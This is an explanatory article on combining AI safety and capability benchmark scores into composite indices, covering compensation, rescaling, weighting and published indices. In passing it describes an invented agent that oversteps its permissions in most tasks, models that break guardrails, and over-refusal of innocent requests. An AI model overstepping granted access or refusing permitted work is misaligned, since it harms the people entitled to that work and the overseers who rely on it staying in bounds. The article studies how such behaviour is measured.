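# How to combine AI safety and capability evaluations into one index

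## What a composite index is and what the combining rule decides

A composite index combines several separate measurements into one number. The Human Development Index, for example, combines measurements of a country's health, education and income. AI researchers and testing organisations now publish similar indices for language models, built from the results of many tests. Each result that goes into an index is a sub-score, and the formula or procedure that turns the sub-scores into the index is its aggregation rule. The rule determines whether a model that does badly on one test can make up for it on another, and much of the argument about composite indices is about whether it should be able to.

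### What an evaluation yields

An AI evaluator usually gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, marks each response, and reports the rate at which responses earn a given mark. In an explainer on safety evaluations, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) writes that evaluators record, among other things, how often a model answers correctly, whether its responses show an unwanted feature such as bias, and how useful people rate its help. Some studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model, and report the difference as "uplift".

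A score of 0.80 can mean quite different things on two safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items), because benchmarks reward different behaviour and mark it in different ways. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and coded each response as 1 or 0. On HarmBench, whose prompts ask for help with something harmful, a model generally earns a 1 by refusing. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts only look harmful, it earns a 1 by answering, and on TruthfulQA it earns a 1 by telling the truth. One benchmark uses a simple match against set strings of text to mark responses, while another uses a second language model as judge.

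Evaluation scores are also only indirect measures of what people want to know. Evaluators don't carry out a biological attack to measure the risk of one, so they test something more practical, such as whether the model can supply the relevant information. CSET calls such measurements proxies, and an index that combines them is also a proxy.

The standard manual on composite indices is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It was written with indices of countries in mind, but its reasons for and against combining scores also apply to AI evaluations. One number is easier to interpret than a long table, shows change over time, and draws attention from journalists and the public. But it also invites simplistic conclusions, leads to disputes over the weights (the numbers that set how much each sub-score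 counts), and can "disguise serious failings in some dimensions".

The handbook quotes a description of two camps among statisticians. The "aggregators" think that a single summary number captures something real and gets policy makers' attention. The "non-aggregators" would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators, because any weighting seems arbitrary to them. The European Commission (2023) calls such an uncombined set a scoreboard. A scoreboard is a serious alternative to an index, and probably better for some purposes.

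### How to build an index

The OECD handbook sets out ten steps for building a composite index. The first is to define the concept, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". A common mistake at this stage is to mix inputs with outputs. For example, an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products measures neither effort nor results. An AI index would make the same mistake if it added how much safety testing a developer did to how safely its model behaved.

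Next the builder chooses sub-scores for their relevance and quality, not just their availability. The builder also has to decide how to handle gaps in the data. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 169 had complete responses on all eight benchmarks, so an index has to leave out the other 23 or fill in their missing data. Finally, the builder checks which sub-scores move together, since two tests of nearly the same behaviour can make it count twice.

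The builder then puts the sub-scores on a common scale (normalization), weights them, and combines them into the index using an aggregation rule. The OECD's statisticians stress that all weights are value judgements, including equal weights, whatever method produces them. Next, the builder recomputes the index under other defensible choices to see how far the results shift (sensitivity analysis), examines the sub-scores to find what drives the results, and compares the index with other measures. The last step is deciding how to display it.

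A shorter version of the same procedure, the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, warns that defining the concept and choosing the indicators may take up to two thirds of the total time. Most of its steps apply to both scoreboards and indices, but an index also requires normalizing, weighting, aggregating and assessing the impact of uncertainties. The first three involve further choices, and the fourth assesses how much those choices matter.

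### Compensation

Compensation means that a high sub-score makes up for a low one. The OECD handbook illustrates it with two imaginary countries scored on inequality, environmental degradation, GDP per head and unemployment, presumably scaled so that higher is always better. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on everything. Both total 24, so an equally weighted average ranks them the same, although life in them would be very different.

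A geometric mean, which multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root, gives the lopsided country 2.14 and the even one 6. This still allows some compensation, since the lopsided country could match the even one without improving its three bad scores, but only by raising its 21 to 1,296. *Composite Indices Construction* (Mazziotta and Pareto, 2022) calls such rules partially compensatory, and calls rules that allow no compensation non-compensatory. The OECD advises that neither the ordinary average nor the geometric mean is suitable if the index's builder has decided that economic growth cannot make up for environmental damage.

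Whether a high sub-score can make up for a low one depends on what the things they measure are for. A correlation between two sub-scores does not show that they are substitutes. In Mazziotta and Pareto's counterexample, places with many hospital beds tend to have many hospital doctors, but a surplus of doctors does not offset a shortage of beds.

Compensation can enter an AI safety index without anyone choosing it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which do well on HarmBench also tend to do well on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests (the correlation is 0.89), and that both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between -0.67 and -0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more innocent ones. Five of the eight benchmarks in the study test the refusal of harmful requests, and only one is classed as a test of over-refusal. If a model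 becomes more suspicious of everything, and so gains 10 points on each of the five, loses 40 on OR-Bench-Hard and stays the same on the other two, its plain average over the eight rises by 1.25 points.

An invented example makes the combining rules easier to compare. Three models each have four sub-scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. One sub-score, "staying within authorized scope", is the share of tasks in which a model, working as an agent with computer access, touched only what it had permission to touch.

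| | Reasoning | Coding | Refusing misuse | Staying within authorized scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Model A is the most capable of the three and refuses most requests for misuse, but it oversteps its permissions in four tasks out of five. Model B is middling at everything. Model C is weak at reasoning and coding but mostly behaves as it should.

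No model here is at least as good as another on all four scores. If one were, any sensible rule would rank it higher. Anyone who ranks A, B and C therefore has to decide which high scores can make up for which low ones. Each of the three comes first under at least one well-known rule.

### Formative and reflective indices

Whether compensation makes sense depends partly on how the sub-scores relate to what the index is about. *Indexing vs. Measuring*, a short note on measurement models, uses temperature as an example. The heat of a room causes the readings on the thermometers in it. If one of five thermometers reads far below the others, we would suspect that it is faulty, and averaging the five reduces the error. An index of this kind is reflective, meaning that its parts are symptoms of a single hidden quantity.

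In the note's other example, socioeconomic status, the relationship is reversed, because income, education and occupation make up a person's status rather than result from it. An index whose parts make up the concept is called formative. A low income is therefore part of the person's status, not a measurement error that a good education could correct.

*Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) collects three checks for telling whether indicators are symptoms of one underlying quantity or parts of a formative index. The first is to imagine the underlying quantity changing and ask whether all the indicators would move with it, then to imagine a single indicator changing and ask whether the underlying quantity would move. The second is to drop an indicator. If social interaction is measured by time spent with friends, family, strangers and coworkers, leaving out coworkers changes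 what is being measured, whereas leaving out one of several thermometers only makes a temperature measurement slightly less precise. The third is to examine the correlations, since symptoms of one quantity should all correlate positively with each other, but the parts of a formative index need not.

(Bollen and Bauldry in fact think that the two-way division is too simple. They separate parts that *cause* a hidden quantity, without fully determining it, from parts that a researcher merely adds up by formula. For statistical modelling this matters a lot. It matters less for a published index, which is always an exact function of its sub-scores.)

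A reflective index is at least a reasonable choice for AI capability. The best-known one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes how Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to jointly estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, and the index treats all the scores as signs of one ability.

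Safety scores do not fit that picture well. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to explain the differences between models by one hidden factor, it accounted for 47% of the variance and fitted poorly by the usual statistical standards. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77%. The first two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01). The names only describe which benchmarks cluster together, and the researchers concede that they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three, but the evidence against a single factor looks solid, at least for these eight benchmarks.

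Capability and safety together look even less like one quantity. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that a composite of two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success on a set of retail customer-service tasks, at -0.44 with the outcome of a test for agentic misalignment, and at 0.08 with a jailbreak outcome. The comparisons use only about twenty models, so the exact values are not very reliable.

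An index over model A's four scores is formative, because there is no good reason to think that skill at coding and respect for permissions are the same underlying quality. The 0.20 is therefore a fact about the model. If all four scores were symptoms of one quality, the 0.20 would look like a measurement error beside 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, and it would be right to let the other three scores pull it up.

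Compensation may still be appropriate. In an index of status, a high income may well offset a short education, if that is how one thinks of status. But the builder has to defend the exchange as a judgement about what matters, because it can't be derived from the statistics.

### Ranking, tracking and deciding

According to the OECD handbook, an index should be judged by how well it fits its purpose. People use AI indices for at least three purposes: to rank models, to track progress, and to decide whether a model is acceptable. A combining rule that suits one of these purposes can be unsuitable for another.

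Only the order matters in a ranking. A buyer choosing between A, B and C needs to know which is best for the job, but not by how much.

Tracking progress requires measuring the distances between scores on a scale that doesn't change. Ranks aren't enough, because they stay the same if every model improves by the same amount. The OECD's statisticians accept fixed weights for following a set of variables over the years, but say that weights should change over time when the aim is to define best practice or set priorities, so these two uses of one index conflict. Different uses can also require different data. According to *Frontier Lag*, Epoch takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across the settings in which someone has tested it, such as different levels of thinking effort. This is sensible for tracking what AI can do at its best, but for a safety score one might well want the lowest.

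Deciding whether a model is acceptable differs from ranking it, because the model is compared with a minimum standard instead of with other models. A ranking always puts some model first, even if none of them is fit for release. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that safety benchmark scores already inform decisions to release models. The handbook is less help with these decisions because it deals with indices that compare and rank countries.

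A gate is the natural tool for such a decision. It gives no credit for other sub-scores until a chosen one reaches a fixed value. Where to put the gate depends on the job. A researcher who wants a model to work on mathematics problems, on a machine with no network connection, might reasonably choose A for its reasoning despite the 0.20. A company about to give an agent access to customer records might reject A because of that 0.20 alone.

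## Putting different scores on one scale

The OECD handbook notes that builders can sometimes skip normalization, the step that puts sub-scores on a common scale. One index of firms' readiness for online business used only percentages of firms, and rescaling them would have lost information. Most AI sub-scores are percentages too, so builders may be inclined to average them without rescaling.

Percentage scores can vary much more on one test than on another. Suppose models score from 20 to 90 on a mathematics test, and from 97 to 99 on a test of refusing harmful requests. A plain average then ranks them almost entirely by mathematics. If the builder rescales each test so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, a two-point difference in refusal counts as much as a seventy-point difference in mathematics. The choice of scale therefore affects how much each test counts, even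 when the builder gives all the tests equal weight.

### Six ways to rescale a score

The last column of this table applies each method to model B's reasoning score from the invented example, in which A scored 0.90, B scored 0.65 and C scored 0.50.

| Method | Formula for a score x | B's 0.65 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max over the models tested | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 0.38 |
| Fixed minimum L and maximum U | (x − L) / (U − L) | 0.65, if L = 0 and U = 1 |
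| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | −0.20 |
| Ratio to a reference model | x / reference model's score | 0.72, if A is the reference |
| Correction for chance | (x − c) / (1 − c), where c is the score expected from guessing | 0.53, if every question has four options |
| Log-odds | ln(x / (1 − x)) | 0.62 |

Min-max rescales the scores on every test to run from 0 to 1. The OECD's statisticians warn that one extreme value can distort the result, and that the method can exaggerate small differences, as with the refusal test. It also makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the pool. For example, suppose we normalize only two sub-scores by min-max, reasoning and staying within authorized scope, and average them with equal weights. We then add a model D that is worse than the other three on both tests.

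| | Reasoning | Staying within scope | Index before D joins | Index after D joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Model D | 0.10 | 0.10 | | 0.00 |

Adding D changes all three original index scores and moves C above B, although A, B and C behave exactly as before. D lowers the minimum for reasoning from 0.50 to 0.10, which raises C's normalized reasoning score from 0 to 0.50. If D's scores had fallen within the existing ranges, the original index scores would not have changed. The OECD handbook points out that new data can move the minimum and maximum even when they are taken over all years instead of one, and that the builder then has to recalculate the old index values to keep them comparable.

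Fixed bounds solve this, and the Human Development Index uses them, but Welsch (2005) writes in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* that choosing them is "never free of arbitrariness". One pollution index in his survey sets its bounds at 50% and 500% of the US air quality standards. Setting a measure's bounds further apart shrinks the differences between cases on that measure, so the bounds also act as weights. If the upper bound is something like a human expert's score, a good enough model will score above 1.

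A z-score measures how far a model's score is from the pool's average, in standard deviations. The average and standard deviation both change as models join the pool. The OECD's statisticians note that extreme values have a greater effect on the index. Below-average scores also become negative, which rules out a geometric mean.

When Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp (2024) built leaderboards for language models in eight languages in *Encoder vs Decoder*, one of their criteria was that adding a model should barely affect the others' scores. A plain mean meets this criterion but ignores the different ranges of the tests, while an average of ranks discards the size of the gaps between models. Their compromise sorts the models on each test, gives the best one a score of 1, and works down the list. Whenever a model is significantly worse than the one before, the score increases by the gap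 between them, divided by the standard deviation of all the models' scores. The final score is the average over the tests, so a model with 1.44 is on average 0.44 standard deviations behind the best. They concede that this meets the criterion only partly, because a new model changes the standard deviation, though less and less as more models are added, and a new best model changes all the other models' scores.

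Dividing each score by a reference model's score gives a ratio that is easy to explain ("20% better than last year's model"), but the ratio becomes unstable when the reference model scores close to zero. Choosing a different reference model can also reverse a ranking.

Correction for chance rescales scores so that the score expected from pure guessing becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. On a four-option test, 0.40 becomes 0.20 and 0.70 becomes 0.60. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, but a model that can rule out two wrong options and guesses between the other two will score 0.50 on average without knowing any of the answers. The correction also increases score differences by a third on four-option tests and doubles them on true-or-false tests, so this method changes the effective weights as well.

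Log-odds spread out scores near the ends of the range. Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40. This makes sense if one thinks that cutting errors by a factor of ten is a bigger achievement than going from 50% to 60% correct. However, scores of exactly 0 or 1 become infinite, and near the ends a single question can change the result a lot.

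### Which comparisons survive a change of scale

To convert a length from yards to centimetres, we multiply it by 91.44. If one plank is twice as long as another in yards, it is also twice as long in centimetres. Scales like this, where the zero is fixed and only the unit is a matter of convention, are called ratio scales.

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, with both the unit and the zero set by convention. The ratio of two temperatures therefore depends on the scale: 20°C is numerically twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Converting between them preserves the order of temperatures and the ratios between differences, so a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C on either scale.

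The OECD handbook shows how this can affect an index. Its example divides an imaginary country's temperature and humidity by the leading country's values, then averages the two results. Between 2003 and 2004, the index rises from 0.94872 to 0.94875 with temperatures in Celsius, but falls from 0.96477 to 0.96452 with the same temperatures in Fahrenheit. These changes are too small to appear in the handbook's rounded table, but we can learn little about the country from an index whose direction depends on the temperature unit.

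Min-max scaling and z-scores don't have this problem. Subtracting the minimum or the mean removes the original zero, and dividing by the range or the standard deviation removes the original unit. But both methods take their new zero and unit from the pool of models being compared, so the scores are very sensitive to which models are in it.

### Which means suit which scales

Ebert and Welsch worked out which index formulas avoid such reversals in *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004). They call an index meaningful if its ranking stays the same under every permissible change of scale. According to Welsch, which formulas qualify depends on whether the zeros are fixed and whether each sub-score's unit can change independently of the others.

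| What can change by convention | Index formulas whose rankings survive |
|---|---|
| Every sub-score's unit and zero, independently | None that uses more than one sub-score |
| Every zero independently, but one shared unit | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Every unit independently, but fixed zeros | Weighted geometric mean |
| One shared unit, with fixed zeros | Any power mean (a family that includes the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means) |

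The table assumes that the index changes smoothly with the sub-scores, that it rises whenever any sub-score rises, and that the trade-off between two sub-scores doesn't depend on a third. The geometric mean also requires positive sub-scores.

Welsch uses Dutch pollution data from 1980 and 1985 to show how the arithmetic and geometric means differ. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while the load of plant nutrients, expressed as phosphorus, rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The arithmetic mean falls from 258 to 255. Ten kilotons of nitrogen do as much damage as one kiloton of phosphorus, so the nutrient load can equally be expressed as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. The arithmetic mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls in both cases, because multiplying one input by ten multiplies both years' means by the square root of ten.

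Many published indices ignore these conditions. Some water quality indices combine temperature with masses of pollutants, which according to Welsch no formula can do meaningfully. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Böhringer and Jochem, 2007) surveyed the sustainability indices in use and concluded that they fail basic scientific requirements, which makes them "rather useless if not misleading" for policy advice.

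That verdict is probably too harsh for averages in general, because the theorem assumes the weights stay fixed when the units change. If the rate of exchange between the sub-scores is known, the builder can adjust the weights whenever a unit changes, and the ranking stays the same. Phosphorus and nitrogen have such a rate because they cause the same kind of damage, but sulphur dioxide and phosphorus don't.

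### Averaging ratios to a reference

Computer engineers had a version of this argument in the 1980s. They timed machines on a set of programs, divided each time by a reference machine's time, and averaged the ratios. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean should be used instead.

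The same thing can happen with two language models and two tests. Model X scores 40 and 30, and model Y scores 20 and 50.

| Reference model | Arithmetic mean of ratios: X | Arithmetic mean of ratios: Y | Geometric mean of ratios: X | Geometric mean of ratios: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Y | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The arithmetic mean of the ratios favours whichever model is not the reference. Y's ratios are 0.5 and 1.67 when X is the reference, and X's are 2 and 0.6 when Y is the reference. Dividing by a small number gives a large ratio, so the reference model's weakest tests count the most, and those are often the tests on which its rival looks good. The plain average of the original scores is 35 for both models, so the choice of reference alone decides the winner. The geometric mean favours X by a factor of 1.10 with either reference.

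Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, argued that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He took an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, with three processors and two programs that make up 60% and 40% of the work. The weighted average running times were 28 for processor X, 38 for Y and 32 for Z, so a user running that mix of programs would wait longest for Y. But the weighted geometric means were 26.4, 23.0 and 30.3, which made Y look fastest. Smith advised aggregating first, using total time, and dividing by a reference only afterwards.

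An index isn't necessarily correct just because it stays consistent when the reference changes. Smith's argument works because the seconds spent on different programs add up to a total running time. AI evaluations sometimes have an equivalent. If a company knows that 70% of its tasks will be coding and 30% will be writing, and the tests resemble those tasks, then a weighted arithmetic mean of the success rates estimates the share of tasks the model will complete. But a reasoning score and a refusal rate don't add up to any such total, so Smith's solution isn't available for most indices that mix the two.

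### What zero means

*Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) lists being "more robust to rescaling (ratio-scale)" as an advantage of the geometric average. The condition in brackets matters, because subtracting the same number from every score can change the ranking. Suppose X again scores 40 and 30, and Y now scores 70 and 18. Y is ahead, with a geometric mean of 35.5 to X's 34.6. If a model could get 10 points on each test by guessing, we might subtract 10 from every score. X then has 30 and 20, Y has 60 and 8, and X is ahead by 24.5 to 21.9.

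The subtraction removes more than half of Y's 18 but only a third of X's 30, and the geometric mean responds to proportional changes. Dividing by 0.9, the second half of the chance formula, affects both models equally and can't change their order. Y's arithmetic mean is nine points higher than X's both before and after the subtraction. A geometric mean therefore needs a true zero, where the thing being measured is absent, which a raw percentage doesn't guarantee.

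A model that knows nothing should score about 0.25 on a four-option test by guessing, so the baseline should be 0.25 rather than zero. Correcting for chance moves this baseline to zero, which is sensible if models guess roughly at random when they don't know the answer, but an unlucky model can then score below zero. Tests with open answers mostly avoid guessing, but a zero on one doesn't necessarily mean that a model has no ability in the subject. A model that solves no research-level mathematics problems may still be good at school mathematics, so its zero reflects the difficulty of the test at least as much as the model's ability.

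Min-max scaling gives the lowest scorer in the pool a 0, even if its raw score is well above zero. In the OECD handbook's example of 23 countries, Singapore has 7.1 years of schooling per adult, which ties for the lowest figure. Min-max turns this into 0, whereas dividing by the best country's figure gives 0.59. In a geometric mean, the 0 would count as no schooling at all unless the builder set a small positive floor.

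A model that can't tell harmful requests from innocent ones can still score well above 0 on a refusal test. If it refuses 70% of all requests, it scores 0.70 on a test like HarmBench, which rewards refusing, and 0.30 on one like OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering. The two scores add up to 1 whatever share it refuses. If the index is meant to measure judgement about requests, its zero is therefore at a sum of 1, and finding it takes both scores.

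The scale has a second natural zero at its other end, where the model never complies with a harmful request. Suppose model P refuses 99% of harmful requests on one test and 80% on another, while model Q refuses 90% on both. Q looks safer by the geometric mean of the refusal rates (0.90, against 0.89 for P), but P looks safer by the geometric mean of the failure rates (0.045, against 0.10 for Q), even though both calculations use the same test results and a natural zero.

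An arithmetic mean of log-odds ranks the models the same way whether we use refusal rates or failure rates, because switching between them only changes the sign. It puts P first, at 2.99 against 2.20. But P's lead depends heavily on its 99% score, and if that figure comes from 100 prompts, one more failure would lower P's mean by 0.35.

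## Weighted averages and single-factor models

The weighted arithmetic mean multiplies each sub-score by a weight and adds up the results:

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights usually add up to 1, so four equally weighted sub-scores each get 0.25. In the invented example, model A then ranks first with 0.70, even though it oversteps its permissions in four tasks out of five. C scores 0.688 and B scores 0.65.

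A scores 0.40 higher than C on reasoning and 0.35 higher on coding, but 0.05 lower on refusing misuse and 0.65 lower on staying within scope. The gains exceed the losses by 0.05, so A's unweighted average across the four scores is 0.0125 higher.

### Weights as rates of exchange

Index builders often treat weights as degrees of importance and give the largest weight to whatever they think matters most. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, argue that this is a mistake in any weighted average, because the weights determine how large a gain in one sub-score offsets a loss in another. If one sub-score falls by a point, the index falls by that sub-score's weight. Each point gained on a second sub-score raises the index by the second one's weight. To leave the index unchanged, the second sub-score must therefore rise by the first weight divided by the second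 weight.

The weights in a weighted average depend on the units of the indicators, even though the indicators' importance doesn't. Munda and Nardo imagine a sustainability index that includes GDP and the percentage of species under protection. If 100 million euros of extra GDP makes up for losing one percentage point of protected species, the weight on species has to be 100 million times the weight on GDP. If the index's builder switches to GDP per head, and 100 euros per head makes up for the same loss, the ratio is only 100. The switch raises the weight on GDP a millionfold relative to the weight on species, without any change in how much the builder values the economy.

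Normalization doesn't remove the problem. In Munda and Nardo's example, the highest GDP is 100,000 million euros and the highest GDP per head is 32,000 euros. As a fraction of the highest value, the same compensation is 0.001 for GDP and about 0.003 for GDP per head, so the weights still have to differ by a factor of three.

Munda and Nardo accept only one way of setting the weights of an average, which they call the trade-off method. The index builder takes two cases that differ on two sub-scores, adjusts one score until the cases seem equally good, and calculates the ratio of the two weights from the adjustment. With n sub-scores, n − 1 of these judgements and the requirement that the weights add up to 1 determine all the weights.

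Suppose someone would trade coding for reasoning one for one in the example with four sub-scores. They would want 0.20 more on reasoning to accept a 0.10 lower score on refusing misuse, and 0.30 more on reasoning to accept a 0.10 lower score on scope. The weights are then 1/7 each for reasoning and coding, 2/7 for refusing misuse and 3/7 for scope. With these weights, C scores 0.76, B scores 0.65 and A scores 0.57.

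Munda and Nardo add that the method can't be applied when the scores are uncertain. That seems too strict, since the builder can ask about imaginary models with exact scores. A bigger difficulty is that an average trades one score for another at the same rate whether the scores are high or low. Someone might accept a drop in scope from 0.95 to 0.85 in exchange for a 0.30 gain in reasoning, but refuse a drop from 0.25 to 0.15 for any gain in reasoning, and no set of weights can express that view. Munda and Nardo say that a builder who wants weights to mean importance has to use a rule that doesn't let a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, and they recommend rules that compare cases in pairs.

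Small changes in the weights can also change the ranking. If we raise the weight on scope from 25% to 27% and split the rest equally among the other three factors, C overtakes A. B comes first if the weights are 60% on reasoning, 40% on scope and zero on the other two. So each of the three models can come first under some set of weights, and equal weights are just one choice.

### Double counting and spread

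In the example, reasoning and coding measure nearly the same thing: A scores 0.90 on both, B scores 0.65 on both, and C scores 0.50 and 0.55. Weighting them separately counts capability twice, and A's first place depended on this. If we instead average them into one capability score and give equal weights to capability, refusing misuse and scope, C leads with 0.74, followed by B with 0.65 and A with 0.63.

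Duplicate tests can influence a ranking more than their combined weight suggests. If an index gives equal weight to three tests with equal spread, and two always agree while the third is unrelated to them, the pair has two thirds of the weight but accounts for 80% of the variance between models. Because the two tests move together, their deviations from the mean add up before being squared, so the pair contributes four times as much variance as the third test.

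Grouping similar tests into categories and weighting the categories reduces this problem. Deciding which tests belong together requires some judgement, because correlated tests can still measure things that matter separately, like the hospital beds and doctors in Mazziotta and Pareto's example.

A test with a wider spread of scores also has more influence on the index, as in the earlier comparison of a mathematics test with a refusal test. If two uncorrelated tests have equal weights and standard deviations of 20 points and 2 points, the first accounts for 99% of the variance in the index. If a point is worth the same on both tests, the second should have little influence, because models hardly differ on it. But the imbalance is a fault if the builder chose equal weights to give the two tests equal influence.

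### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a weighted average of capability scores. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, from November 2026, which has four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects with many source files | 15% |
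| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business applications | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks at the command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 | Physics problems | 10% |
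| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions answered correctly | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 1 minus the rate of hallucination | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

One point on FrontierCode therefore counts as much as three points on AutomationBench-AA, and a rise of one percentage point in the share of factual questions a model answers correctly offsets a two-point rise in its hallucination rate.

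Some of the exchange rates are less visible. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, a gain of 100 rating points within that range adds 0.75 points to the 100-point index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that gain for ratings still within the range, without changing the published weight.

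AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a guardrail, which is a condition that holds at the start and that the model must not disturb. But the index averages this score with others, so other tests can make up for the lost credit. On version 4.3 of the index, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 68.5% on this test and 53 overall. If Astra had broken a guardrail in all 657 tasks and everything else had stayed the same, its index would have fallen by only 3.4 points, to about 50, level with Claude Fable 5.

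Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index aren't comparable. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in August, and 51 on version 4.3 in September. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1, in results Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, and 50 on version 4.3. Between versions 4.1 and 4.3, the company added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, removed the science test GPQA Diamond, and replaced two agentic tests, one of them with a harder edition. Opus 5's 12-point drop is twice the gap between first and sixth place on version 4.3.

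The category weights changed too. The General category's weight was 18% in June, 30% in September and 25% from October, although its contents also changed. Regular updates keep the tests hard enough to separate the best models, but anyone who wants to measure progress has to rerun old models on the new version.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular fields, such as finance and law, whose weights have a clearer basis. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, each weight follows how often a capability appears in real tasks in the field. In the finance and accounting index, for example, agentic knowledge work gets 30% and business knowledge gets 25%. An average weighted this way comes close to estimating the share of the field's work a model could do. However, a task's frequency isn't the same as its value, since a mistake on a rare task can do the most harm.

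### Averages of domains and grades

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an "AGI score" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), they define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains from a leading theory of human cognition: working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing, speed, mathematics, literacy, general knowledge, and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each domain gets a score from 0 to 100, and the AGI score is the plain average of the ten. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 58.

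GPT-5's AGI score of 58 includes a zero for long-term memory storage. A system with that zero and full marks everywhere else would score 90. Fourati objects that a system that fails completely at memory or perception isn't general, whatever its average, and recomputes the scores with other kinds of mean. The objection has some force because the definition mentions versatility, which a plain average doesn't measure. Raising memory storage from 0 to 30 adds three points to the AGI score, the same as raising any other domain by 30.

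The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, using experts' judgements instead of test scores. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven experts then gives each company a letter grade in each domain, although not every expert grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades within each domain. It then averages the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

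| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | F | D- |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | D- | D |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | F | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | D | D |
| Overall | 37 | C+ (2.66) | D- (0.88) | F (0.65) |

Z.ai and xAI both fail three domains, but Z.ai passes overall and xAI doesn't. Z.ai passes because of its C- in current harms, the only domain in which it has the higher grade. The six domains have equal weight, including existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

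Each expert decides how much each indicator counts within a domain. If the experts weighted the indicators equally, an existential safety indicator would count for 1/24 of the total and an information sharing indicator for 1/60. Nobody outside the panel can tell what weights they actually use, because individual grades are confidential. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistent grading. Averaging letter grades also treats a rise from D to C as equal to a rise from B to A, and nothing in the grading ensures that they are equal.

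A plain average can also combine very different hazards. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, publishes a Risk Index for models. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes it as the average of six tests, including one that checks whether a model answers biology questions that could help with weapons and one that measures overconfidence on exam questions. A model can therefore become ten points riskier on the biology test and keep the same average by becoming ten points less overconfident.

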